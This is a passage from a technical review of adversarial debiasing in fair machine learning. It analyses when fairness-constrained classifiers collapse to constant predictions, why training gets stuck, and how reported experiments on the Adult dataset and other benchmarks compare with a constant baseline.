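- Q₁ + Q₃ ≥ 1.
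- P₁Q₁ + P₂Q₂ < P₃Q₁, so group 0 has few positive labels relative to the size of group 1.

If the classifier predicts "yes" for everyone, the only change that could improve accuracy is to predict "no" for part 1, which gains P₁(1 − 2Q₁). But this lowers group 0's true positive rate by P₁Q₁ / (P₁Q₁ + P₂Q₂), and group 1 has to lose the same share of its "yes" predictions, which lowers accuracy by P₃(2Q₃ − 1) times that share. By the fifth condition, this loss is more than P₁(2Q₃ − 1), which by the fourth condition is at least P₁(1 − 2Q₁), the whole gain. Changing only a fraction of part 1 scales the gain and the loss equally, so it doesn't help.

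Pinzón and colleagues also give a small example with a single yes-or-no feature x, which shows that the conflict is not confined to those five conditions:

| Group | x | Share of population | Share with positive label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 37.5% | 45% |
| 0 | 1 | 12.5% | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | 25% | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 80% |

Predicting "yes" for everyone is 65% accurate. Predicting "no" for the first row raises accuracy to 68.75%, the highest possible, but it reduces group 0's true positive rate to 36% while group 1's stays at 100%. Reducing group 1's rate to 36% as well would lower accuracy by at least 17.1 points, which is more than the 3.75 points gained. The constant is therefore the best fair classifier here, even though the features are informative.

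This result is about accuracy, and probabilities can still be useful in the same example. Suppose a model outputs 0.76 for the second row and for a random 36% of group 1, and 0.60 for everyone else. These outputs are calibrated, satisfy equal opportunity and carry information about the label, so they have lower cross-entropy than a constant output. But both values are above 0.5, so the hard prediction is "yes" for everyone. Constant hard predictions can therefore be optimal even when constant probabilities are not.

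Pinzón and colleagues also found that a classifier can satisfy equal opportunity and beat every constant if each group contains some people whose probability of a positive label is above 1/2 and some whose probability is below 1/2. The example doesn't meet this condition, because nobody in group 1 has a probability below 1/2, but the Adult dataset does. Among the people for whom the ordinary regression predicted "yes", 73% of the women and 75% of the men had high incomes, and most of the others in each group have probabilities well below 1/2.

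### The frontier for equalized odds

*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) gives the most general theory for equalized odds, which some papers call separation. It measures usefulness by I(Ŷ;Y) and unfairness by I(Ŷ;A|Y), and characterizes how much usefulness is attainable at a given level of unfairness. The result covers labels and protected attributes with any number of values, and it does not depend on the model or the training method.

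The two quantities add up to I(Ŷ;(Y,A)), the information that the prediction carries about the label and the group together. This total has an upper limit, but the limit alone does not force a trade-off, since all of that information can be about the label.

Xu also proved that the frontier is concave if a model can use one of two predictors at random and output which one it used. Each further equal reduction in unfairness then reduces usefulness by at least as much as the one before. Concavity also means that the optimum for a given λ is where the frontier's slope equals λ. A constant has zero unfairness and zero usefulness. It can be optimal only if no useful predictor satisfies equalized odds exactly, so that the frontier starts at zero on both axes, and if the slope there is no greater than λ.

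Xu shows that the starting point can be calculated if the features are independent of the group given the label and every label occurs in every group. The best predictor that satisfies equalized odds is then exactly as useful as the best one that ignores the group, so the objective favours a constant only if the features are useless to begin with. The first condition is demanding. Xu accepts that raw data may violate it, and no comparably simple formula covers data that does. The Adult dataset is an example, because "Husband" and "Wife" reveal sex at any income.

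### Exact solutions for linear models

For linear models, we can determine exactly when the optimum becomes trivial. Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti (2019), in *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning*, studied an encoder that compresses the features linearly, followed by a linear predictor of Y and a linear adversary, both with squared-error loss. The problem is not convex, but they solved it in closed form.

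Suppose the features have been rescaled to be uncorrelated with variance 1. Let c_Y be the list of their covariances with the label and c_A the list of their covariances with the protected attribute. With λ as the weight on the adversary's loss relative to the task loss, the solution depends on the matrix

B = λ c_A c_Aᵀ − c_Y c_Yᵀ

The best encoder keeps only the directions that belong to B's negative eigenvalues. *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers* (2021) states that the best number of dimensions for the encoding equals the number of negative eigenvalues. If B has no negative eigenvalues, the encoder keeps nothing and the prediction is constant.

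A direction g is worth keeping if (g·c_Y)² > λ(g·c_A)². This is the earlier information comparison with explained variance in place of mutual information. With a single feature, the encoder becomes trivial once λ reaches c_Y²/c_A². With several features, there is usually no such λ. Unless c_Y and c_A are collinear, some direction is uncorrelated with A but still correlated with Y, so it is worth keeping for any λ.

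The optimal model can be almost constant even when an exact constant is not optimal. As an invented example, take c_Y = (0.3, 0.1) and c_A = (0.4, 0). If only the first feature were available, a constant would be optimal above λ = 0.09/0.16 = 0.56. The second feature is uncorrelated with A, so the optimum never becomes constant, but as λ grows, the variance in Y that the encoder explains falls from 0.10 towards 0.01.

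Zhao and colleagues reached a matching result for squared error without restricting the encoder to linear functions. They assumed that the features determine both Y and A. Let V_Y and V_A be the variances and ρ the correlation between Y and A. When the features are Gaussian, the lowest value of the objective, measured relative to a constant, is

½ [ λV_A − V_Y − √((λV_A − V_Y)² + 4λV_A V_Y(1 − ρ²)) ]

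If ρ² is below 1, this is negative for every λ, so some predictor always beats the constant. If ρ² = 1 and λ ≥ V_Y/V_A, it is zero and the constant is optimal.

Sadeghi and colleagues applied their solver to the Adult dataset. It compressed the 14 features into one dimension, from which a classifier predicted income with 84.1% accuracy, about 9 points better than a constant. An adversary with a hidden layer guessed sex from that dimension with 67.4% accuracy, no better than always answering "man". This is only weak evidence that the dimension is independent of sex, because accuracy can miss leakage. For example, "man" is also the best guess for everyone given only the hard predictions of the ordinary regression by Zhang and colleagues, despite the 17-point gap in selection rates. The solver's result does show that an exact solution for Adult can be far from constant.

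### When collapse is the right answer

Suppose the predictor can tell the groups apart and randomise its outputs, and the task loss is cross-entropy. For demographic parity, a constant can then be optimal only if the features are uninformative about the label within both groups. If they are informative in even one group, the predictor can give a high output to the half of that group more likely to have a positive label and to a random half of the other group. This output is independent of the group and informative about the label, so it achieves a better objective value than a constant at every λ.

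If the features don't help predict the label within either group, the prediction can carry information about the label only by carrying information about the group. I(Ŷ;Y) then cannot exceed I(Ŷ;A), so a constant prediction is optimal for every λ of 1 or more. This includes the case where the label is the group.

Equalized odds makes collapse easier to justify because the features need to be uninformative in only one group. If the features are independent of the label in group 0, every predictor has a true positive rate equal to its false positive rate there. Equalized odds then requires the two rates to be equal in group 1 too, however informative its features are. A lender with full credit histories for one group and none for the other would be in this position.

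A constant is optimal under even weaker conditions when the objective is accuracy. Under demographic parity, predicting "no" for everyone is the most accurate rule if the groups' highest probabilities of a positive label, weighted by each group's share of the population, average at most 1/2. Suppose the highest probability is 0.60 among men and 0.20 among women, and two thirds of the population are men. The weighted average is about 0.47, so a constant is best, although an unconstrained classifier would select some of the men.

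Limits on the model can also make a constant optimal. A predictor whose only feature is related to both the label and the group cannot separate the two, so its break-even weight is finite.

Adult meets none of these conditions. The features predict income among both women and men, and some people in each group have a probability of high income well above 1/2. A logistic regression that receives the sex column can also apply different thresholds to women and men, as the one in the toy scenario did. Under both demographic parity and equalized odds, some predictor is better than a constant at every λ, so if a model collapses on Adult, training has failed to find such a predictor.

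## How training gets stuck at a constant when better predictors exist

On the Adult dataset, some useful predictor always has a better objective value than a constant, but training can still end at a constant. Fairlearn's tutorial *AdversarialFairness Fine Tuning* calls this "a real problem on this dataset" and says the predictor and adversary get stuck in a local minimum that favors one class. The objective gives two reasons to expect this, one for a perfect adversary and one for a limited adversary. Experiments point to other causes, mainly adversaries that lag behind the predictor and learning rates that are too high. Sometimes only the hard predictions are constant, and the soft ones remain useful.

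### The penalty jumps as soon as predictions differ

The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). An almost constant predictor has a logit of the form b + εg, where b is the logit of the overall base rate, g is a mean-zero score computed from the features, and ε is a small number that sets how far the predictions spread.

- The task loss falls by about ε Cov(g,Y), which approaches zero as ε does.
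- The information about the protected attribute does not shrink. For any ε other than zero, people with different scores get different outputs, so a perfect adversary can recover g from Ŷ, and I(Ŷ;A) = I(g;A).

Compared with the constant, the objective therefore changes by about

λ I(g;A) − ε Cov(g,Y)

If g carries any information about A, then for every λ above zero, a step away from the constant makes the objective worse once ε is small enough.

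As an invented example, take two groups of equal size and one yes-or-no feature x, which is "yes" for 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0. The label is positive for 70% of people with x = yes and 30% of the others. A constant is the best predictor only above λ = 4.1. The table uses λ = 1:

| Output for x = no / yes | Fall in task loss | Penalty λ I(Ŷ;A) | Objective compared with the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
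| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0 | 0 | |
| 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.012 worse |
| 0.48 / 0.52 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.005 worse |
| 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.015 better |
| 0.30 / 0.70 | 0.082 | 0.020 | 0.062 better |

The best predictor is in the last row, but the first steps towards it make the objective worse.

A small step from the constant toward a score that predicts Y improves the objective if the score is exactly independent of A, because it then incurs no penalty. A flexible enough predictor can produce such scores on Adult. But even a weak dependence on A incurs its full penalty as soon as the predictor leaves the constant. If no weighted sum of the features is exactly independent of A, the constant is therefore a local optimum along every direction for a logistic regression.

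Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, analysed a related objective that rewards a representation for information about the label and penalises it for information about the input. A constant representation is a stationary point of this objective too, but it stops being a local minimum once the weight on the reward is large enough. When they trained models to tell handwritten 0s from 1s with 20% of the labels flipped, accuracy stayed at chance for weights below 3.25 and then rose sharply. Their representations are random, so one that departs slightly from a constant carries little information about either the label or the input, and the reward and the penalty shrink together. An ordinary predictor's outputs are not random, so a perfect adversary can learn just as much from them after they are scaled down.

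But gradient training would not necessarily get stuck at this local optimum. The penalty is the same in every row of the table after the first, so its gradient does not push the outputs together. The task gradient pushes them apart, so a run that starts at 0.49 and 0.51 and follows the exact gradient moves away from the constant. Someone who saves the model version with the lowest objective could still choose the constant over the versions just after it.

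The same jump is a known problem in generative adversarial networks (GANs). For groups of equal size, I(Ŷ;A) is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their outputs, a measure of how much two distributions differ. In *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) calculated this divergence for points on two parallel lines a distance θ apart. It is 0 when the lines coincide and log 2 for every other θ, so it gives no usable gradient. They proposed limiting how steeply the adversary's output can change, which gives a distance that shrinks smoothly with θ. In debiasing, the same kind of limit turns the jump in the penalty into a slope that gradient training can follow back to the constant.

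### How a limited adversary can hold the predictor at a constant

Suppose that the adversary's logit can change by at most a for each unit of change in the predictor's logit. Against a small step εg, the adversary can then lower its loss by at most about aε|Cov(g,A)|. The predictor lowers its task loss by ε Cov(g,Y), so the step improves the objective only if

Cov(g,Y) > λ a |Cov(g,A)|

In the example, let g be +1 for x = yes and −1 for x = no. Then Cov(g,Y) = 0.20 and Cov(g,A) = 0.10, so λa must be below 2 for training to move away from the constant. With λ = 1 and a = 5, a small step of size ε lowers the task loss by 0.2ε but adds a penalty of 0.5ε, so gradient training moves the predictor back toward the constant. This happens while both outputs are between about 48.8% and 51.2%. Outside that range, the penalty levels off and the predictor can continue to 30% and 70%.

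A steeper adversary pulls harder but over a smaller range, which at a = 50 is only 49.8% to 50.2%. The argument also assumes that the adversary reaches its maximum slope before the predictor changes further. Near a constant, the gradient that steepens the adversary is proportional to ε, so reaching that slope can take many updates. The trap is therefore most likely to matter when something else has already brought the predictor close to a constant.

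To first order, a limited adversary penalises only covariance with A, while a perfect adversary penalises every kind of dependence. As with the linear models, a predictor with several features can therefore usually move away from the constant at every λ when the adversary is limited, which a predictor with a single feature cannot do.

Counts published by Zhang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the threshold on Adult. If g is the ordinary regression's hard prediction, Cov(g,Y) is 0.100 and Cov(g,A) is 0.038, so the trap requires λa above 2.6 under demographic parity. Under equalized odds, only the covariance within each label counts, and the threshold is 6.8. At AIF360's default λ of 0.1, a would have to exceed 68. In a default run, its adversary reaches a slope of only about 4 near the base rate, because its weights start small and the optimiser Adam moves each by only about the learning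 rate per update. This trap is therefore unlikely to cause collapse at AIF360's default settings. These thresholds are for plain descent on the objective, however, while AIF360 and Fairlearn both use the three-term update.

If the adversary is limited, the predictor can also raise the adversary's loss without removing any information. Suppose the predictor outputs 0.239 for every woman and 0.241 for every man on Adult. A perfect adversary would have a loss of 0. An adversary with a = 5 has a loss of about 0.62, close to the 0.635 it would have against a constant prediction.

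### When the adversary lags behind

The predictor trains against the current adversary, not the best possible one. The current adversary's loss is only an upper bound on H(A|Ŷ), so the predictor can raise it without removing information about A. *Stabilizing Adversarial Invariance Induction from Divergence Minimization Perspective* (Iwasawa, Akuzawa and Matsuo, 2020) demonstrated this on artificial data with three groups of points. After about 40 steps, the training adversary's loss rose sharply, often above the theoretical maximum of H(A). But the loss of a new classifier, trained afterwards on the same representations, stayed the same or fell. The gradient had moved each group's points away from where the adversary recognised them, but not towards the other groups.

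For some adversaries, the loss has no upper limit. Suppose that 67% of people are men, the predictor outputs 0.24 for everyone, and the adversary's logit is 0.7 plus twice the change in the predictor's logit. If the predictor lowers every output to 0.002 before the adversary updates, the task loss rises from 0.55 to 1.48, but the adversary's loss rises from 0.63 to 6.2. At λ = 1, the objective improves by 4.7, even though the new predictor is still constant and less accurate. The adversary can undo this by adjusting only its bias, and the task gradient then pulls the outputs back up. But if the adversary keeps lagging, the predictor can keep improving its objective by giving everyone the same extreme answer. Zhang and colleagues' adversary passes the prediction through a sigmoid, which keeps it between 0 and 1, so the adversary's loss is limited as long as its own weights stay bounded.

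Gradient reversal makes this worse because the predictor gets a weak gradient when its output clearly reveals the group and the adversary is confidently right, and a strong gradient when the adversary is already confidently wrong. The usual alternative in GANs reverses this pattern by training the predictor to make the adversary give the wrong answer. *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Shu et al., 2018) reports that this change stabilised some initial experiments, but recommends trying both versions. Iwasawa and colleagues found the alternative unstable too, and argue that it still depends only on the adversary's current decision boundary.

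More adversary training reduces the lag. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (Moyer et al., 2018) suggests that over-training the adversary may help because it brings the gradient closer to that of the best adversary. When Iwasawa and colleagues experimented on artificial data, eight adversary updates per predictor update worked much better than one, the number AIF360 uses, but training was still unstable and slow. They also tried λ = 10 on rotated handwritten digits. This appeared to remove more information about the rotation, but the representations and the digit predictions had become random.

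### Cycles and learning rates

Ganin and colleagues wrote that training with gradient reversal converges to a saddle point, where neither model can improve through a small change to its own weights. Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022) showed in *Domain Adversarial Training* that this convergence depends on the learning rate. Because the models are trained on opposing objectives, their weights can circle an equilibrium without reaching it.

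Near an equilibrium, complex numbers u ± iv describe the motion. A negative u pulls the weights inwards, and v makes them rotate. When the rotation is stronger than the pull, training is stable only if the learning rate η satisfies

η < 2|u| / (v² − u²)

Acuna and colleagues give an example with u = −3 and v = 99, for which the formula requires a learning rate below about 0.0006. (The paper prints 0.0062, ten times too high.) In their experiment with handwritten digits, Adam diverged at learning rates above 0.001, while ordinary gradient descent was more stable. AIF360 and Fairlearn both use Adam with a starting learning rate of 0.001. The limit depends on the task, so these defaults are not necessarily too high for Adult, but they may be close to it.

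*Stable Distribution Alignment Using the Dual of the Adversarial Distance* (2017) offers further evidence that the opposing updates in adversarial training cause instability. It replaced the adversarial objective with an equivalent one that doesn't need them, and results stayed close to the best solution at most learning rates.

Kehrenberg and colleagues (2020) warn in *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations* that the cycles can occur whatever the adversary's capacity, even if it trains to convergence before every predictor update. In their tests on celebrity photographs, an adversarial baseline predicted whether people were smiling with only 52% accuracy, and all its fairness gaps were 0.00. They do not say whether cycling was the cause.

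In the one-feature example, training can cycle through a constant predictor. The task gradient and the adversary's gradient lie along the same line, so the projection in the three-term update removes the whole task gradient. Let k be the adversary's slope and set λ = 1. Near the constant, the predictor's spread ε falls at a rate proportional to k, while k rises at a rate proportional to ε. With very small steps, ε² + k² stays the same, so the point (ε, k) moves in a circle. The predictor goes from useful to constant, then to reversed predictions, and back through the constant. Larger steps widen the circle. A run that stops after a fixed number of updates may stop near the constant. With more features, part of the task gradient usually remains after the projection and can break the cycle.

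### Saturated and dead units

Large steps can also leave a network unable to recover. Fairlearn's tutorial ends its predictor with a sigmoid, so the task gradient passes through the sigmoid. In single-precision arithmetic, a sigmoid returns exactly 1 for logits above about 17, and its computed gradient is then exactly 0. If a large step pushes every logit past that point, the predictor outputs 1 for everyone and stops learning. AIF360 avoids this by calculating the task loss directly from the logits.

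AIF360's model can also get stuck because its 200 hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output 0 for any negative input and then pass no gradient back. A unit with a negative input for every record is "dead". If all 200 die, only the final bias still affects the output, and training adjusts it until the model predicts the overall base rate for everyone, about 0.24 on Adult. The Fairlearn tutorial uses "leaky" units, which keep a small gradient for negative inputs and so can recover.

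The adversary can saturate as well. In AIF360, it multiplies the predictor's logit by 1 + |c| before applying a sigmoid. If this multiplier reaches 10 while all predictions are near 0.24, the sigmoid outputs about 0.00001 for everyone, so the adversary can hardly distinguish the predictions and sends almost no gradient to the predictor. Nearly constant predictions can then keep revealing sex, though saturation does not cause a collapse by itself.

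### What Zhang and colleagues changed

Zhang and colleagues report that their method was "often touchy" and quickly diverged with the wrong settings. At first it also ran into local minima on the Adult dataset, and many of the resulting models were closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, which was the target. The researchers do not say that any of these models made constant predictions.

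The first of their three changes was to add 1 to |c| in the adversary's multiplier, making it 1 + |c|. With |c| alone, the adversary could set c = 0, which turns every prediction into 0.5 before the adversary uses it. They thought this might be a difficult local minimum to escape. An adversary in that state sends no gradient to the predictor, so the likely result is an ordinary biased model rather than a constant one. The added 1 doesn't rule this out completely, because the adversary can still ignore the prediction by setting its later weights to zero.

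The second change is to increase the adversary weight during training, setting α = √t at step t. They found that this made it much easier for the predictor to raise the adversary's loss and led to stricter equalized odds. The weak early penalty should also help the predictor move away from a constant, but only briefly, because α reaches 10 after just 100 steps.

The third change makes the predictor's step size proportional to 1/t to avoid divergence. Between steps 100 and 10,000, α grows tenfold and the step size falls to a hundredth, so their product falls to a tenth. In plain gradient descent, the penalty's part of each step scales with that product. Adam largely cancels changes in the gradient's overall size, so a growing α mainly gives the penalty more influence over the step's direction.

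A shrinking learning rate can also keep a predictor stuck at a constant. The code in Fairlearn's tutorial starts with a learning rate of 0.01 and cuts it by 0.5% at every step. After 1,000 steps, each weight can move by only about 0.013 more, however long training continues. A predictor that is constant by then has little chance of recovering. AIF360 lowers its learning rate much more slowly, by 4% every 1,000 updates, and keeps λ at 0.1 throughout.

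### When only the hard predictions are constant

Only 24% of people in the Adult dataset have high incomes, so shrinking predictions towards the base rate can push high ones below the 0.5 threshold. Suppose debiasing halves the distance between every logit and the logit of 0.24. A person then needs an original prediction above 0.76 to stay above 0.5. If the distance shrinks to a quarter, the person needs one above about 0.97. With enough shrinkage, every hard prediction is "no".

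This kind of shrinkage keeps the predictions in the same order, so the AUC stays the same, and a lower threshold would restore useful hard predictions. The early release of AIF360 hides this because it returns only hard predictions thresholded at 0.5 and discards the new probabilities.

Predictions can shrink toward the base rate without anything having gone wrong. Removing information about sex can also remove information about income, and calibrated predictions based on less information usually lie closer to the base rate. If none of them exceeds 0.5, "no" is the most accurate answer for everyone given those predictions. A low selection rate, such as the 5.2% at one point during training in Fairlearn's tutorial, therefore does not by itself show whether the predicted probabilities have collapsed too.

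### Is this mode collapse?

Fairlearn's tutorial calls the problem "mode collapse", a term from GANs. In a GAN, this means that the generator, the network that produces the artificial data, maps many different random inputs to the same output. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017), complete collapse is rare, but partial collapse is common, for example when many images show the same dog. A collapsed predictor also gives the same output for many different inputs, and both failures arise when two networks train against each other.

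*Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) describes how a GAN's adversary learns to recognise a repeated output and gives it low scores, after which the generator switches to another kind of output. Mode collapse in GANs therefore tends to involve repeated switching. In debiasing, however, the adversary has no way to penalise a constant prediction.

Adversarial debiasing also has a different objective from a generative adversarial network. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) showed that the ideal generator reproduces the whole distribution of the data, so a collapsed generator fails at the adversarial task itself, whereas a predictor that collapses to a constant still meets the adversarial objective and fails only at the separate prediction task.

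Arjovsky and colleagues attribute mode collapse to training a generator against a fixed adversary, which leads the generator to put all its outputs where that adversary scores them highest. They argue that fully training their slope-limited adversary makes this impossible. The closest parallel in debiasing is a predictor that moves everyone to the same extreme because the adversary adapts too slowly. More adversary training should help there too, but it does not remove the local optimum at a constant, which exists even when the adversary is perfect.

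## Reported experiments set beside a constant

A useful and fair predictor exists on the Adult dataset, but training can fail to find it. Published experiments rarely show how often this happens, because researchers compare their debiased models with ordinary models rather than with a constant predictor. None of the papers and tutorials that follow reports a constant predictor's scores beside its adversarial results, so all such scores here are calculated from the share of each label in the data.

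A simple way to compare experiments is to measure how much of the ordinary model's accuracy gain over a constant predictor remains after debiasing. Zhang and colleagues kept 84% of that gain on the Adult dataset.

### Raising the adversary weight on Adult

Zhao and Gordon trained a network with three hidden layers (500, 200 and 100 units) on 30,162 Adult records and tested it on 15,060. Their adversary had one hidden layer of 50 units and predicted sex from the predictor's last hidden layer. They varied only the adversary weight λ, which they write as ρ. The joint error in the table is the sum of the men's and women's error rates.

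| Model | Error | Joint error | Difference in error rates | Demographic parity gap | Gain over constant kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.115 | 0.189 | 100% |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.116 | 0.190 | 98% |
| λ = 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.106 | 0.113 | 94% |
| λ = 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.106 | 0.032 | 90% |
| λ = 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.112 | 0.028 | 50% |
| Constant "no" (calculated) | 0.246 | 0.423 | 0.197 | 0 | 0% |

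Debiasing with λ = 5 removes five sixths of the parity gap and lowers accuracy by 0.9 points. Raising λ from 5 to 50 lowers accuracy by another 3.5 points and narrows the gap by only 0.4 points. A gap measured on a test set of this size has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so that improvement could be chance.

Each group's error rate also follows from the sum and difference of the two groups' rates. At λ = 50, the model is wrong for about 24% of men and 12% of women. A constant "no" would be wrong for 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women, so the model's remaining accuracy gain over the constant comes entirely from its predictions for men.

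However, the λ = 50 model is not nearly constant. To be that accurate for men, it must predict "yes" for at least 7% of them, and because the parity gap is small, it must also predict "yes" for at least 4% of women. At least about half of its "yes" predictions for women must be wrong, compared with 27% in Zhang and colleagues' ordinary regression.

Going by the counts from that regression, cancelling a random 57% of its "yes" predictions for men would shrink the parity gap to 2.8 points and keep 51% of the gain over a constant. Training with λ = 50 therefore did about as well as random cancellation, and λ = 5 did far better.

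A high adversary weight can make predictions bad without making them constant. *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (2025) warns that if the weight is too high, the model may raise the adversary's loss by making inaccurate and idiosyncratic predictions. The paper gives the example of a coin flip, which would satisfy the bias constraint but be useless.

### Fairlearn's tutorial runs

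The Fairlearn tutorial that calls collapse "a real problem on this dataset" also includes the log of a training run. The predictor has one hidden layer of 200 units, the adversary has 3 units, and the adversary weight is 0.3√t at step t. The code checks the model every 50 steps and stops training once the parity gap is below 3 points, accuracy is above 80% and the selection rate is between 1% and 99%. The run met these conditions at the third check, after at most 150 updates, or about half of one pass through the training data.

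| | Parity gap | Accuracy | Predicted to be high earners | High earners found | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 0.03 points | 61.5% | 59.9% | 95% | 73% |
| Second check | 0.00 points | 79.6% | 5.2% | 18% | 59% |
| Third check | 0.35 points | 80.9% | 9.0% | 29% | 63% |
| Final model, test data | 3.34 points | 80.6% | 9.1% | 28% | 63% |
| Constant "no" (calculated) | 0 | 76.1% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

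The first three columns come from the tutorial, and the last two follow from them and the base rate of 23.9%.

Like Fairlearn's user guide, the tutorial treats an income of $50,000 or less as the positive label, so the selection rate of 0.9093 in its final test output is the share of people predicted to have low incomes. In the training log, however, the selection rate must be the share predicted to have high incomes. At the third check, the log gives a selection rate of 0.0904 and an accuracy of 0.8088. Since 76% of people have low incomes, a model that predicted low incomes for only 9% of people could not be right about 81% of them. All selection rates in the table are for high incomes.

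The final model is partly collapsed. It predicts a high income for 9% of people when 24% have one, and it identifies 28% of the high earners, compared with 62% for the ordinary regression of Zhang and colleagues. Three quarters of its high-income predictions are right, so it makes them too rarely rather than at random. Its accuracy is 4.5 points higher than that of a constant prediction. Randomly changing the ordinary regression's high-income predictions to low until it reached the same parity gap would leave it about 5.1 points above the constant.

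The stopping rule could not have caught this, because its limits on the selection rate exclude only models that give at least 99% of people the same answer. At the second check, the model predicted that 5.2% of people were high earners and failed only because its accuracy was 0.4 points too low. The first model was less accurate than a constant prediction but had the best balanced accuracy of the three, so a higher threshold might have made it the most useful.

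The logged parity gaps are also doubtful. The gap is 0.35 points at the third check, but the same model has a gap of 3.34 points on the test data, above the rule's limit of 3. The standard error on the test data is only about 0.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two gaps. The gap of 0.00 points at the second check is suspiciously exact for a model that still predicts "yes" for 5% of people.

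A second tutorial, Fairlearn's *Basics & Model Specification of AdversarialFairness*, trains a smaller predictor on the same data with the default adversary weight of 1. It predicts a high income for 2.1% of women and 51.5% of men, a parity gap of 49 points, which is almost three times that of the ordinary regression. The tutorial acknowledges the large disparity but calls the accuracy, about 90% for women and 72% for men, "quite good". Always predicting "no" would be correct for about 89% of women and 70% of men. The model is close to that constant for women but predicts "yes" far too often for men.

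Other researchers have also trained models that neither collapsed nor became fair. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports an accuracy of 81.6% and an AUC of 0.83 for adversarial debiasing on Adult. The parity gap averaged 16.3 points, with a standard deviation of 7.5. That average is little better than the gap expected without debiasing, and the spread suggests that the method worked much better in some runs than in others.

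### How much accuracy there is to lose

Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) ran 45,079 experiments for *FFB*, a benchmark comparing methods that build fairness into training. It covers 14 datasets, most with two protected attributes. The team used gradient reversal for adversarial debiasing and tried 14 adversary weights from 0.2 to 4.

With most methods, a larger weight on fairness reliably gave a fairer model. The results for adversarial debiasing were instead scattered across the plots of accuracy against fairness, and Han, Chi and colleagues concluded that the method was hard to control. The objective itself is an unlikely cause on Adult, where a constant beats the ordinary regression only above λ = 6.6. The scatter is better evidence of unstable training. Not every adversarial method had this problem. LAFTR, which combines an adversary on a hidden representation with a penalty for losing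 information about the input, had the most stable fairness results in the benchmark.

The adversarial results appear as plots rather than tables, and the main plots divide each accuracy by that of the ordinary model. On that scale, a constant would sit at 0.88 for Adult but at 0.99 for KDD Census, where a total collapse would look like a negligible cost. The plots therefore don't provide a count of collapsed runs. But the benchmark does list the label ratios and the accuracy of ordinary models, which show how much accuracy a collapse can destroy:

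| Task | Constant (calculated) | Ordinary model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS mobility | 76.5% | 76.8% | 0.3 points |
| KDD Census income | 93.7% | 94.9% | 1.2 points |
| Bank marketing | 88.5% | 91.2% | 2.7 points |
| German credit | 70.0% | 75.4% | 5.4 points |
| Adult income | 75.2% | 85.4% | 10.2 points |
| COMPAS reoffending | 54.6% | 67.1% | 12.4 points |
| ACS income | 58.8% | 82.3% | 23.5 points |
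| Smiling in celebrity photographs | 51.7% | 90.0% | 38.3 points |

The ACS tasks come from the American Community Survey, and COMPAS is a dataset of criminal defendants in Florida. The constant's accuracy on Adult is 75.2% here rather than 76.1% because the benchmark uses the smaller version of the data.

The ACS mobility results show that hard predictions can be nearly constant without an adversary. The ordinary model is barely more accurate than a constant, although its AUC of 0.73 means that its probabilities are informative. Its parity gap between men and women is only 0.18 points. Han, Chi and colleagues advise against using this dataset for fairness research because it shows so little bias. But nearly constant predictions always have a small parity gap, so this one may reflect the 0.5 threshold more than the data.

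The adversarial baseline that Kehrenberg and colleagues tested on celebrity photographs had 52% accuracy, about what a constant prediction would score (last row). Because there were 38 points of accuracy to lose, this is one of the clearest reported cases of full collapse.

### Even and uneven labels

In their study of distribution-level fairness measures, Han and colleagues trained adversarial models on four tabular datasets, using ten data splits. They trained these models for 40 passes through the data and the ordinary models for 10. The constants in this table use the label ratios from FFB. For the two ACS tasks, those ratios come from smaller samples, so the true constants may differ by a few points.

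| Dataset and protected attribute | Ordinary accuracy | Debiased accuracy | Constant (calculated) | Parity gap before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 85.52% | 76.34% ± 0.61 | 75.2% | 21.84 → 0.31 |
| Adult, race | 85.54% | 80.03% ± 1.78 | 75.2% | 19.27 → 3.89 |
| KDD Census, sex | 94.84% | 93.66% ± 0.17 | 93.65% | 4.75 → 0.35 |
| KDD Census, race | 94.94% | 93.72% ± 0.29 | 93.65% | 2.64 → 0.14 |
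| ACS income, sex | 81.78% | 78.42% ± 0.85 | about 59% | 9.14 → 0.32 |
| ACS income, race | 81.80% | 77.72% ± 0.28 | about 59% | 9.57 → 0.45 |
| ACS employment, sex | 81.78% | 77.71% ± 3.59 | about 54% | 5.49 → 1.15 |

On KDD Census, debiasing removed almost all of the gain over a constant prediction. On Adult, about 11% of the gain remained when the protected attribute was sex and 47% when it was race. The ACS models kept roughly four fifths of their gain and still had small parity gaps.

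The labels are much more balanced in the ACS tasks, which probably explains part of this pattern. Shrinking predictions towards a base rate near 50% still leaves many on each side of the 0.5 threshold.

Only the hard predictions seem to have collapsed on KDD Census. Han and colleagues also report average precision, which measures how well a model ranks people with positive labels above the others. A constant's average precision equals the share of positive labels, here 93.65%. The debiased models reached 98.62% for sex and 99.13% for race, close to 99.45% and 99.50% for the ordinary models. The debiased models' probabilities could still rank people well, so a different threshold might have recovered useful decisions.

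The standard deviations also limit how many runs could have collapsed completely. If one of the ten ACS employment runs had scored 54%, the standard deviation would have been about 8 points instead of 3.59. For Adult with race, at most one run could have ended at the accuracy of a constant prediction, so most of the accuracy loss came from smaller drops across many runs.

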